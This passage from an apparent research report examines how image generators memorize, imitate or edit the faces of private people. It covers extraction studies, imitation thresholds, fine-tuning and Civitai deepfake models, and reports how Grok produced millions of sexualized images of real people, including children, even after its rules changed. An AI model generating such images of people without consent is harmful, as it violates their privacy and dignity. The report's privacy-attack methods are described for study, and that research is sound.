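Stable Diffusion 1.4 often reproduced less than a face, since it tends to distort faces and some outputs show only a torso. The authors point out that a tattoo, a haircut or a pose can still identify someone. They also found images that combined details from different photographs, including one with a tattoo from one photograph and hair from another. No real person looks like that mixture, but someone who knew the tattoo's owner might still recognize the tattoo.

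The evidence that these images are copies is good, but it depends on human judgment. The authors checked their own labels by showing 70 volunteers a source picture and two generated ones and asking which contained copied elements. The volunteers' answers agreed with the labels, but the volunteers came from the authors' personal networks, and nobody asked them whether two faces belonged to the same person. The study doesn't report a face recognition score or a reaction from anyone who knows the models pictured. This gap is small for the printed examples, in which the pose, clothing and background also match, but larger for the mixtures.

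Yarkoni and colleagues compare their results with those of the earlier searches of Stable Diffusion 1. The last column of the table was added because the four studies counted different things.

| Study | Prompts | Images per prompt | Copies | What counted as a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 350,000 | 500 | 109 | Near copy of a whole picture |
| Somepalli and colleagues | 9,000 | 1 | 170 | Any object copied from a training picture |
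| Webster | 30,000 | 500 | 153 | Near copy of a picture, or of all but one region |
| Yarkoni and colleagues | 108 phrases | about 100 | 67 | A template that recurs behind different designs |

The last row shows that an attacker with a good guess about the source needs little effort. The 40% rate can't be generalized to ordinary prompts, because the researchers chose phrases from the kind of website they already suspected.

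The team searched two public collections of prompts to see whether real users type such phrases. The phrases appeared in 12,706 of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts and 818 of 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts. The team then ran 35 of the shortest matching prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4, which produced copied templates for 8 of the 20 Midjourney prompts and 7 of the 15 Stable Diffusion prompts. The output for "Walter White wall mural", which names a television character, contained parts of a picture from the web.

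The 40% and 47% rates apply to very short prompts containing a phrase already known to trigger copies. Longer prompts probably trigger fewer. Even if the 40% rate held for all 12,706 Midjourney prompts, they would produce about 5,000 copies, or one per 1,400 prompts overall, and most would show a rug or a phone case. But this estimate covers only 43 phrases from a handful of shops. Nobody has searched similarly for phrases from other trades that reuse one photograph many times, such as estate agents, dentists or stock photo libraries.

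Safeguards that operators apply during sampling work poorly against copied templates. Yarkoni and colleagues tried a recent detector for partial copies. It caught 72% of the copied templates, but 48% of its alarms were false. The accompanying fix reduced the number of phrases that produced a copy from 28 to 22, and some of the corrected images no longer showed the requested product. The researchers think the method assumes that a copy depends on one particular prompt, whereas any prompt that includes the product name triggers a template.

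### Searching without a prompt

The searches described so far depend on guessing the right words, so they would miss a private person's portrait if a model held it under a caption nobody thought of. Sharma and Martiniani (2026) searched without a prompt in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*.

Sharma and Martiniani start with any picture, or with pure noise, add a chosen amount of noise, let the model remove it, and repeat the process on the result for 10,000 rounds. With little noise, the picture fades to a plain colour or a simple pattern. With more, it changes from scene to scene and sometimes returns to nearly the same picture after each round. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, two living rooms lasted for thousands of rounds. Sharma and Martiniani treat a picture that persists like this as likely memorized and search the web for the original.

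The pictures Sharma and Martiniani recovered were of two living rooms, company logos, golf bags and backpacks, along with placeholder images from shopping sites. Both living rooms are also among the pictures that Somepalli and colleagues had found Stable Diffusion copying most, which supports the method. Portraits appeared briefly in some runs, but none of the stable pictures that Sharma and Martiniani traced to a source shows a person.

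The researchers generated faces only as a check, using prompts that earlier studies had shown to trigger copies. After the model had settled on the Lotz portrait, they removed her name from the prompt and ran 1,000 more rounds. The portrait remained throughout in four of five runs. A news photograph from a prompt about Prince lasted equally well, but one of the footballer Freddy Adu was lost in all five runs. Some portraits are therefore stored firmly enough that the model keeps reproducing them without the name, while others depend on it.

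This does not show that a prompt-free search would find most stored faces, because Sharma and Martiniani did not measure what fraction of the memorized pictures their method reaches, and many runs produced the same few scenes. An attacker also has to control the noise during generation, which rules out services that return only finished pictures. But on models that anyone can download, an attacker can use the method without knowing who is in the training data. The experiments took less than 1,000 hours in total on one graphics processor.

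### Autoregressive models and face generators

An autoregressive model predicts each piece of a picture from the earlier ones, so it may complete a training picture when given the opening pieces. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*. For each of three large models, they picked the 5,000 training pictures that the model predicted most accurately, gave the model the beginning of each, and let it generate the rest.

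The model VAR-d30 completed 698 pictures almost exactly, or 14% of those tried. RAR-XXL completed 36, and MAR-H, which includes a small diffusion component, completed 5. The researchers recovered nothing from smaller versions of the same models. They also tried pictures that were not in the training data and recovered none of them, so the completions are unlikely to be lucky guesses.

These figures don't mean that autoregressive models leak more faces than diffusion models. The models were trained on ImageNet, a collection of images sorted into 1,000 categories, and took a category as their prompt instead of a sentence. More importantly, the attacker must already have the photograph to supply its beginning, so nobody could use this method to discover a stranger's face.

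A test that identifies a model's training pictures could help someone who has her own portrait and wants to know whether a developer used it. Kowalczuk and colleagues' test identified 94.6% of VAR-d30's training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of other pictures. The best comparable result for a diffusion model was 6.4%. Kowalczuk's test needs the model's internal probabilities, which a company running a private model does not publish.

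Other programs generate only faces. Researchers use them to create pictures of invented people to train face recognition systems, partly to avoid using photographs of real people. That works only if the generated faces don't reproduce the faces of real people. To check, *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) compares the face embedding of every generated picture with those of the generator's training pictures and looks for unusually close pairs.

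*Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) showed that this kind of check can fail badly. The study applied it to nine collections of invented faces, with a threshold that wrongly matches two different people in 0.1% of comparisons. Nearly every invented face matched someone in two large sets of real photographs, even when the generator had never used those sets. This is mostly because the sets are so large. One of them, CASIA-WebFace, holds 494,000 photographs, so any face should falsely match about 490 of them. The results also depended on the recognition system. When one collection was compared with CelebA, one system reported matches for 0.3% of the faces and another for 97.4%.

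They proposed a different measure. For each invented face they find the most similar real person, and for each real person the most similar other real person. The score is the percentage chance that an invented face has a closer match than a real person does. A score of 50 means that invented people resemble real people about as much as real people resemble one another. Three collections scored above 50 when the team averaged the pictures of each person: IDNet (57), SFace2 (69) and CemiFace (93).

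CemiFace's score had an unusual cause. The method started each invented person from a real one, and 5 of the 55 pictures per person were real photographs. Without those photographs, the score was still about 89. The generator received the real face as an input, so this resembles working from a supplied photograph more than reproducing a memorized one.

IDNet and SFace2 instead trained their generators on CASIA-WebFace, which has about 47 photographs of each of its 10,572 people. Each person had a label, which works rather like a name. The scores suggest that some of the invented people resemble the labelled ones, but the scores measure whole collections and don't show which individuals a friend could recognize.

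### Newer and commercial models

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that researchers still rely on. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tests versions 1.4 and 2.0 and notes that exact copying is much rarer in newer models whose developers removed duplicate images from the training data.

Yarkoni and colleagues tried their shopping phrases on three models from 2024: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux Schnell and Midjourney 6.1. All three produced some copied material, but less than the older models. Given "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt", Midjourney 6.1 still produced pictures close to the original listing, though usually with small changes. Given a long product description copied from Amazon, Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced a distorted picture of a person in the same pose as in the source photograph. The researchers could match the two only because they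 already knew the template. They give examples but no counts for these models, so readers can't calculate a rate.

The decline is probably real, but the test favours the newer models. The researchers found the phrases by testing Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a model trained on other data may have stored different pictures under different words. When they searched DeepFloyd, a model from the same period as the early Stable Diffusion versions, for templates beyond the known ones, they found some that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had not produced.

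Commercial models are harder to examine. Webster had to enter about 100 prompts into Midjourney 4 by hand, and found 15 copies. Outside researchers usually can't fix the starting noise, add noise midway or read the model's probabilities, and they can't check a suspected copy of a face against the company's unpublished training pictures. Midjourney 6.1 is the newest commercial model in any of these studies, and none of them covers the image generators in ChatGPT.

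A developer could run such a search on its own model because it has the training pictures. Imagen is the only closed model here that researchers, including Google staff, tested this way. It is also the one that reproduced photographs that appeared only once in its training data.

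## Can a model draw an ordinary person from a name alone?

The man who types his former coworker's name can get her likeness if the model has learned her face and connects it with her name, even if it doesn't copy any photograph. Two studies have measured how often models do this, one by counting a person's training pictures and the other by looking only at what the model draws. Both suggest that the older open models could not draw most people from their names. Neither study tested private individuals. Some newer generators can also search the web as they work, so they may not need to have learned a face.

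### How many photographs it takes

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, set out to measure the *imitation threshold*, the smallest number of training images of a person that lets a model produce recognizable new pictures of them. Measuring it directly would mean training the same model repeatedly, changing only the number of pictures of one person, until the model's pictures of them become recognizable. The team estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a person with 100,000 available pictures.

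They instead used three existing models, Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.5 and 2.1, whose training data is public. Training data may hold tens of thousands of pictures of one celebrity and a dozen of another, so the team could compare the effects of many different picture counts within a single model, using a different person for each. They chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians whose numbers of pictures varied widely.

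To count the pictures of each person, the team collected up to 100,000 whose captions included the person's name. Because a caption can name someone who isn't in the photograph, the team then used software to compare the faces with up to ten reference photographs it had checked by hand. On average, only about 60% of the pictures showed what the caption named. Some of those captioned "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the name of Tom Cruise's mother, don't include her.

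For each person, the team then generated 1,000 images, using five prompts such as "A photorealistic close-up photograph of X". They scored the likeness as the average cosine similarity between the generated faces and the person's training photographs. They sorted the people by number of training pictures, used a change detection algorithm to find where the average score shifted, and took the first shift as the threshold. Scores were close to 0 for people with few training pictures and reached about 0.5 for those with the most.

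| Model | Threshold for celebrities | Threshold for politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 images | 234 images |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 images | 369 images |

Verma and colleagues suspect that version 2.1 has higher thresholds because it uses a different text encoder. They explain the politicians' lower thresholds by noting that, among people with fewer than 1,000 pictures, politicians had about twice as many that showed them alone.

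To check the result against human judgment, the team asked 15 people to rate how closely generated faces resembled real photographs of 40 celebrities, half of them below the threshold. If a rating of 3 or more out of 5 counts as a likeness, the ratings agreed with the threshold for 33 of the 40 celebrities (82.5%). The threshold is therefore a useful guide for groups of people, but it can be wrong about any one person.

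The method also rests on three assumptions. It treats people as interchangeable, so that a politician with 300 pictures shows what would happen to any other politician with 300. It assumes that nothing else affects both the number of pictures and the likeness. It also assumes that every picture of a person teaches the model equally well, which the team's own exceptions contradict. Cacee Cobb has 706 pictures but is alone in only 6 of them, and the model drew her badly. It also drew Sofia Hellqvist badly, though she has 1,296 pictures, 67 of them alone. A group photograph with one name in the caption gives the model little indication of which face the name belongs to.

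Other exceptions seemed more worrying for privacy because the model drew some people unexpectedly well, but aliases accounted for most of these cases. The actress Thandiwe Newton had only 172 pictures under that name, yet the model's images of her scored 0.26, while those of people with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. Another 12,177 pictures had captions that called her Thandie Newton, and the text encoder represents the two names almost identically. Anyone counting a person's pictures therefore has to include nicknames, maiden names and alternative spellings.

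Verma and colleagues conclude that models cannot imitate people who appear fewer than 200 times in the training data. Their method doesn't support so strong a claim, because it finds where the average score rises and gives little evidence about the people below that point who are easiest or hardest to imitate. They also treat the two groups' similar thresholds as evidence of accuracy, because the gap is tiny compared with a dataset of billions. But one threshold, 364, is over 50% higher than the other, 234, and that difference matters to a person wondering about their own face.

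### Learned faces and invented ones

When a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders can't count the pictures of a person in it. Alper and colleagues therefore designed a test that uses only the images a model generates. The test also needs no photograph of the person, which matters to people who don't want to upload one to find out whether a model has learned their likeness.

For each of the 1,269 Wikipedia names in their collection, the researchers made a near-name by replacing each part with the most similarly spelled alternative that began with the same letter. Katie Holmes, for example, became Kathie Holes. None of the near-names matched anyone in their pool of about 190,000 Wikipedia names. They then asked four models, two from the SDXL family and two from the Flux family, for "a picture of the person" followed by each name, four times per name.

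The first measure, *dispersion*, captures how much the four faces differ from one another. Let $e_i$ be the face embedding of picture $i$, scaled so that its squares sum to 1, and let $\bar e$ be the average of the $k$ embeddings:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert^2$$

With four pictures, the dispersion is $\delta = \tfrac{3}{4}(1-\bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the average cosine similarity between pairs of pictures. Four identical faces give 0, and four faces with no similarity give 0.75. A learned face should have low dispersion because it should look much the same each time. In the base version of SDXL, the near-names had an average dispersion of 0.58, which corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.23. So even invented faces have something in common, presumably because the same name suggests the same sex and background each time.

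Dispersion can mislead when a model has little variety and draws nearly the same face for an unknown name every time. *Centroid similarity* helps in such cases. It takes the average embedding for one name, rescales it to give $\hat e$, and finds the closest match among the averages for all the other names:

$$s_{\text{cen}} = \max_{\hat e'}\ \hat e\cdot\hat e'$$

Unknown names with similar associations tend to produce similar faces, so an invented face usually closely resembles another in the collection and scores high, whereas a learned face is specific to one name and scores low.

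Alper and colleagues checked the two measures against real photographs. Together, the measures explained 58% of the variation in likeness for the base version of SDXL and 33% to 44% for the other three models. The team also tested how well the measures separated real names from invented near-names, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real name ranks above a randomly chosen invented one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

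For the base version of SDXL, the AUC was 0.86 over all names, 0.95 for the more famous half, and 0.76 for the less famous half. For the least famous tenth, it was between 0.41 and 0.56, depending on the model. That is close to guessing, so the models handled the most obscure people on Wikipedia much as they handled people who don't exist.

Fame, measured by Wikipedia page views, correlated with likeness at 0.36 to 0.53, so it accounted for only 13% to 28% of the variation in likeness. Page views are a crude stand-in for the number of training pictures, since an actor photographed constantly in 2010 may get few page views now.

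The Flux models drew fewer recognizable faces than the SDXL models, even though they have 12 billion parameters against 3.5 billion, so size alone evidently doesn't determine whom a model can draw. Users have speculated that Flux's developers rewrote the training captions or removed names from them. Real and invented names could still be told apart fairly well in Flux (AUC 0.78 to 0.79), so a known name did affect the image. The models may have learned something about those people, such as their age or usual style of dress, without learning their faces accurately.

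The results also differed between demographic groups. In the base version of SDXL, the two measures explained 60% of the variation in likeness for White people and 39% for Black people. In one Flux model, they explained 44% for men and 15% for women. The AUC in base SDXL, however, was highest for Black names, at 0.96, compared with 0.86 for White names and 0.77 for Asian names. Asian names had the lowest AUC in three of the four models.

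Alper and colleagues could not fully explain the mismatch. Face embeddings are less accurate for some groups, which makes the likeness scores noisier, and some near-names may suggest a different background from the originals. The samples were also unbalanced, with 938 White people and 73 Black people out of 1,269. Verma and colleagues abandoned one face recognition network because it was poor at telling people of certain groups apart. The test is therefore less reliable for an Asian woman checking her own name than for a White man checking his. The researchers advise against treating a result for any single name as conclusive.

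### Twenty photographs or several hundred

Suppose the former coworker has 20 captioned photographs online, from a staff page, a choir and a few charity runs. Even if all of them were in the training data, they would number less than a tenth of the lowest threshold that Verma and colleagues found for faces. LAION's builders kept about 12% of the images they examined, so at that rate probably only two or three of hers would be included. A model prompted with her name would almost certainly produce an invented face.

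Repetition could change this if, for example, she were the victim of a notorious accident and hundreds of news sites published the same portrait with her name underneath. The model might then reproduce that one photograph, as it did with the Lotz portrait. It is less clear whether it would also learn her face well enough to draw her at a party. Verma and colleagues list the variety of a person's images among the factors that may affect imitation, but they did not measure its effect.

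A person with several hundred photographs, perhaps a town councillor or an amateur runner whom photographers name in captions at every race, is a closer call. If 400 pictures of the runner were in the training data, he would be above both thresholds for Stable Diffusion 1.5. For version 2.1, he would be above the threshold for politicians but below the one for celebrities.

If he has 400 captioned photographs online, far fewer may reach the training data. If 60% of them show him and 12% of those are included, about 29 would remain. Even if every photograph showed him, he would need about 3,300 online to have 400 in the training data. These percentages are rough averages, and the true rate for captioned portraits could be higher or lower, but they suggest that several hundred photographs online would often be too few.

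The kind of photograph also matters, because a runner photographed alone on a finishing straight is much easier for a model to learn than a choir member in the third row. Verma and colleagues' figures therefore suggest that the private people most at risk are those who are often photographed alone and named. Amateur athletes, small-time performers and local politicians fit that description better than most office workers.

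Both studies tested celebrities, politicians and people with Wikipedia articles, not private individuals. The thresholds also come from old versions of Stable Diffusion, and nobody has published one for a current commercial model. Newer models could have lower thresholds, since some large models learn more from each picture. Imagen, for example, copied a few photographs that appeared only once in its training data. But the Flux results show that a newer and larger model can draw fewer people by name. Without the training data, outsiders can't tell which is true of the generators that most people use.

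The test by Alper and colleagues could help, because it needs only finished pictures, but they did not run it on any commercial service. It could also give the wrong answer there. If a service removes names from prompts before the model receives them, its pictures will look as if the model can't draw anyone from a name, even if it can.

### When the face belongs to someone else

Given an unknown name, the model itself usually draws a face rather than producing a blank or refusing, which Alper and colleagues call *identity fabrication*. They illustrated this with the names Zayden Chuckson, Gertrude Schwartz and Mehmet Demir, blending the faces that SDXL drew for each name into one typical face. The blends differed in apparent age, sex and ethnic background, which the model had inferred from the names alone.

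Nothing in a picture generated from an ordinary person's name shows that it is a guess. A woman who wants to know what her new landlord looks like might type his name and get a photorealistic picture of a man of about the right age. If she then complains to neighbours about the man in the picture, she may be describing a man who doesn't exist, or a different man who happens to look like that.

Generating the picture several times gives some protection against mistaking a wrong face for a real likeness. It gives less with models whose outputs vary little, since they can repeat the same wrong face and make it look more credible.

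If a private individual named Michael Jordan ran the test on himself, he could get a strong sign that the model had learned his face when it had actually learned the basketball player's. Alper and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for this. It also doesn't account for people who have changed their names or whose appearance has changed dramatically.

Near-matches are less predictable. The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.1 treats "Thandiwe Newton" and "Thandie Newton" as nearly the same name, so the model might draw a private person with a star's face if their names differ by one letter. But "Jolie Fuster" does not yield Jodie Foster. Alper's team changed every part of each name, which probably moves it further from the original than one extra letter does.

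### Generators that search the web

Everything so far assumes that the face has to come from training. Some image generators can now search the web. If one of them could look up the schoolteacher's name, find her portrait on the school website and use it as a reference, it would need one photograph instead of several hundred.

Google has built the image search a model would need to draw an ordinary person from a name, but has excluded people from it. Its image model Nano Banana 2, released in February 2026, can search for pictures and use them as visual references. The Decoder's *Google explains the differences between its three Nano Banana image generation models* reports that this works especially well for particular buildings, town squares, and animal and plant species, but doesn't work for people. When the article appeared, only developers could use the feature, through Google's programming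 interface. The model itself was released more widely, in the Gemini app and Google Search, according to Google's *Nano Banana 2* announcement.

Google's documentation, *Nano Banana image generation*, states that image search "can't be used to search for people" but doesn't explain how the block works. It could reject searches for a person's name or discard any result with a face in it. The difference would matter for a search such as "staff of Hillside Primary School", which names no one but could return the teacher's portrait.

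The same Google Search tool also offers ordinary web search. When a developer uses only that, Google withholds image results from the generator, but text can still reach it. If a local newspaper describes the teacher as a tall woman in her fifties with short red hair, the model could in principle use those details. The face would still be invented, but it would be better informed than a guess based on her name alone.

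A later edition of Google's *Nano Banana image generation* describes a newer model, Nano Banana 2.1, which is now Google's main choice for developers and also draws on Google Search. Google can tighten or remove any rule of this kind without retraining the model, because the rule is a setting in its tool.

OpenAI's position is harder to determine. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can use live web search data when making images. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* adds that the model can search while it reasons about a request, and that only paying users can get extended results from this mode. The system card doesn't specify whether those searches can pass photographs to the image generator and contains no rule about looking up a named person.

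OpenAI does forbid some of the possible results, including political, sexual or otherwise sensitive images of real people. A photograph fetched from the web would presumably pass through the same input check as an uploaded one. But there is no obvious reason a check for sensitive content would stop an ordinary portrait of a teacher, or an innocent-looking picture of her at a barbecue. OpenAI also has a broader rule against using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. That rule might cover the barbecue picture, provided the service could detect that she was real and had not agreed.

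OpenAI's tests don't settle whether its system can draw an ordinary person from a name alone. The company gave the system 3,112 prompts written to break its rules and ran them repeatedly in thinking mode, producing 6,944 images. Of these, 464 broke the rules, and the checks missed 58 of those, or 0.8% of all the images. The figures combine every kind of forbidden content, with no separate result for real people. They also don't cover polite requests that give a private person's full name and workplace, which is probably how someone would try to get the system to look her up.

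OpenAI used almost the same wording about sensitive images of real people for ChatGPT Images 2.5, and its *Deployment safety* page now lists a system card for version 2.6. An outside researcher could fairly easily test whether a model relies on web search for a likeness by requesting images of consenting people who each have one captioned portrait online, then comparing the results with and without search. Neither company has published such a test in these documents.

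Even if the built-in search is blocked, a short program could find a portrait by name, download it and send it to Nano Banana 2, which accepts up to 14 reference images. Google reminds users in its documentation that they need the rights to the pictures they upload and must not use the results to deceive, harass or harm anyone. Developers can also give the model a link to a public YouTube video and have it make a poster or thumbnail from the frames. Google presents this as a way to capture a video's themes, but the frames could show a private person at a wedding or school concert.

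Google has also made it easier to look up private people within a user's own photo collection. heise online's *Google Photos & Nano Banana 2* reports that users who allow access can have the model draw on their Google Photos library to create pictures of people close to them. Most of these relatives and friends are private individuals, and the permission heise online describes comes from the account holder, who may never have asked them.

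## What changes when the user supplies a photograph?

When a user uploads a photograph, as the pupil did with the teacher's portrait, the model adds only general information about faces, such as how a head turns or how light falls on skin. A user can therefore render almost anyone, as long as a usable picture of them exists.

### Three ways to put a face into a picture

In DreamBooth, the best-known form of fine-tuning, the user pairs pictures of one person with a caption containing a rare word. Training ties the word to the face, much as ordinary training tied Barack Obama's name to his. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025) explain in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* that DreamBooth adjusts most of the model's parameters and combines two errors:

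$$L = \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, c)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \varepsilon' - \varepsilon_\theta(x'_t, c')\rVert^2$$

Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, $x_t$ is a noisy picture of the person, and $c$ is the caption with the rare word. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, uses a noisy picture of somebody else, $x'_t$, with a plain caption such as "a person". Without that term, a handful of pictures of one woman could make every woman the model draws look like her. The standard DreamBooth test set has only four to six pictures of each subject, though its subjects are objects rather than people.

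LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper form of fine-tuning. It leaves each large table of parameters $W$ as it is and trains a small correction made of two thin tables:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If $B$ is 8 columns wide and $A$ is 8 rows high, training adjusts only 16,000 numbers. The correction fits in a small file, which the maker can share with anyone who has the original model.

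Both methods need a new round of training for each person, while generators driven by face embeddings are trained once, in advance, on pictures of many people. A face recognition network then turns the user's photograph into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and an added network converts the list into the kind of input that normally comes from a prompt. Arc2Face and some versions of IP-Adapter work this way, and they need only one photograph. The model stores nothing about the person, so a method for making models forget people would have nothing to remove. Someone who obtained only the list of numbers could also generate the face.

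Direct editing is the easiest method for the user and is now a standard feature of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The user uploads a photograph and describes a change, and the model receives both as input. An edit that changes only the background can leave the face almost untouched, but a new pose or expression requires the model to redraw the face, and the likeness may become less accurate.

For each celebrity in their study, Kramer and colleagues uploaded one photograph to ChatGPT, and viewers who knew the celebrity's name could not tell the generated images from real photographs. But the model's training data probably included those celebrities, so it may not have relied on the uploaded photograph alone. Repeating the test with schoolteachers, and with their pupils as judges, would show how close a likeness the model can produce from the photograph itself.

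The best indication for generators that start from a face is the unusually close match to real people that Borsukiewicz and colleagues found in the CemiFace collection. But embedding-based scores can overstate how good these likenesses are, because the generator's input and the test measure much the same features, and a face that scores well can still look wrong to someone who knows the person.

### Models of real people, ready to download

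For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute searched Civitai and Hugging Face, two websites where users share models, for fine-tuned variants built to produce deepfakes, meaning realistic pictures of identifiable people.

By the end of 2024, uploaders on Civitai had tagged 34,439 model variants "Celebrity", and users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Four in five of these variants were LoRA files, and almost 2,400 appeared in December 2024. Researchers also sorted 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand, using names and descriptions. Just over 2,000 were made to depict a particular real person, and 96% of those people were women, judging by their names.

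Not all the people depicted in the "Celebrity" variants were famous. Uploaders had added an Instagram tag to 1,165 of these variants, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers. The study can't show how many were private individuals, because uploaders chose the tags. It also covers only published models. A man who tunes a model on pictures of his former coworker has little reason to publish it, so the count probably misses many of the cases that matter most here.

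Some of the most popular variants used about 200 pictures of the person, but many uploaders reported using as few as 20. One online tutorial advertised that the process could take 15 minutes. Fine-tuning needs far fewer pictures than the imitation thresholds for ordinary training because it shows the network the same few pictures repeatedly, instead of scattering them among hundreds of millions of others. The coworker's 20 captioned photographs would therefore be enough.

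The figure of 20 comes from uploaders' own descriptions. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not measure how good the likenesses were. Downloads also don't show how many pictures people made, or of what kind. The labels give some idea of the purpose, since 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants carried the tag "sexy".

None of the Hugging Face descriptions examined mentioned the depicted person's consent, although the site's rules already prohibited publishing content without it. Civitai's rules at the time barred suggestive pictures of real people but mainly applied to the sample images displayed. An uploader could therefore comply by choosing modest samples, even if the model could produce anything.

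### What Grok did with ordinary photographs

Fine-tuning takes some effort, but Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, required almost none. At the end of December 2025, Musk's social network X began letting users have Grok alter a picture by typing a short request. Users asked it to undress people or put them in sexual poses, and the results appeared publicly on the network. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that some of the source pictures were ordinary photographs that people had posted online. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes an image made from a child's before-school selfie, as well as images of singers, actors and politicians.

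Three groups tried to measure the scale. According to Computer Weekly, the research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. The New York Times (2026) estimated how many of the images Grok posted were sexualized pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

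| Estimate | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 53% of images showed people in "minimal attire"; 81% of those were women |
| The New York Times | Nine days | At least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 65% of the sample, or about 3 million of 4.6 million images, were sexualized |

Sampling error explains little of the difference between the Times and CCDH estimates. If the CCDH's sample was random, its estimate has a margin of error of only about 30,000 images. The Times counted only women and described its estimate as conservative, while the CCDH also counted men and children. The CCDH's estimate of about 23,000 images of children rests on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

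We can't tell from these totals how many private people Grok depicted. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or establish who had consented. Some of the pictures may show celebrities, invented people or the users themselves, and one person may appear in dozens. We know from individual cases that private people were among the victims, but not how often this happened.

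According to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*, X restricted image generation through Grok on X to paying users on 9 January, and announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. The next day, 29 of the 101 sexualized images of children in the CCDH sample were still available on X. Even after a post was deleted, people could sometimes still open the image at its direct address.

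The new rule also did not work reliably. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters tests in which Grok still produced sexualized images of people even when the user said those people had not consented. The article did not date the tests.

On 11 June 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA*, which found that both companies had broken PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for businesses. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026) summarizes the regulator's reasoning on consent, which was that people who had posted pictures for other purposes could not have expected them to be used this way.

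That also matters for non-sexual images, because the teacher's school did not put her portrait online for pupils to edit either. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports that the commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, recommended suspending the tool until safeguards were in place. xAI accepted only some of his recommendations, and Dufresne used the case to call for powers to fine companies and order them to comply.

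Other regulators have not finished their investigations. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a case on 12 January. An October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) narrows the case to X's duties on illegal content and announces no finding. Ireland's data protection authority is investigating whether X used personal data lawfully.

The European Commission's separate investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, was also undecided in early December, when an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that none of the three annual reports X had published on the risks of its service assessed Grok, and argues that Europe could have acted under rules it already had.

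In the United States, the dispute is now over who is responsible. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI, over sexualized images. In *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, Barmann (2026) quotes Virginia's attorney general, who alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". The company replied that such images have no place on its services and that people who try to make them should face prosecution. In *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the company had already taken that position to court in July, when it sued a South Carolina man over images it alleges he made with Grok.

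Users bear responsibility because they chose each photograph and typed each request. But a company also makes choices when it lets users generate images from any public photograph on its network and posts the results where the subject's friends will see them. When the states sued, no court had yet decided between these two accounts of who is responsible.

### The same function in a family album

A woman scans a cracked photograph of her grandparents' wedding and asks for a clean copy. Her brother adds their father, who was holding the camera, to a group picture. Other people want a presentable portrait for a job application, or a birthday card that shows them on the moon. Like the pupil, they all want the model to keep a private person's face and change something else.

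Someone editing their own selfie has obviously agreed to the edit. Someone editing a photograph of their late grandparents can't ask them, but hardly anyone would object on the grandparents' behalf. A model can't tell from the pixels alone whether a picture is one of these or one that a stranger copied from a school website. A ban on editing recognizable private people would therefore eliminate most of what makes the feature useful to families, while a service that allows every edit relies on the user's honesty.

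When a model restores an old photograph in which a face is only a blur, it has to invent the missing detail and may produce a sharp picture of somebody who never existed. A grandchild who never met the person in the photograph would not notice the error.

X's rule of 14 January takes a middle course, forbidding one kind of result and leaving the rest of the function alone. It allows the wedding photograph and the birthday card, but also the image of the teacher in a prison cell, because the teacher is fully dressed.

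There is little evidence on the ratio of legitimate to abusive uses. About 14% of the fine-tuned variants that Hawkins and colleagues sorted by hand depicted a particular real person, so most served other purposes, though some of those were also sexual. The share was 7% for Stable Diffusion and 29% for Flux, which suggests that it depends heavily on the model and its users. Even at Grok's worst, the CCDH classified about a third of the images as not sexualized, but nobody checked whether those were harmless.

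### Does memorization still matter?

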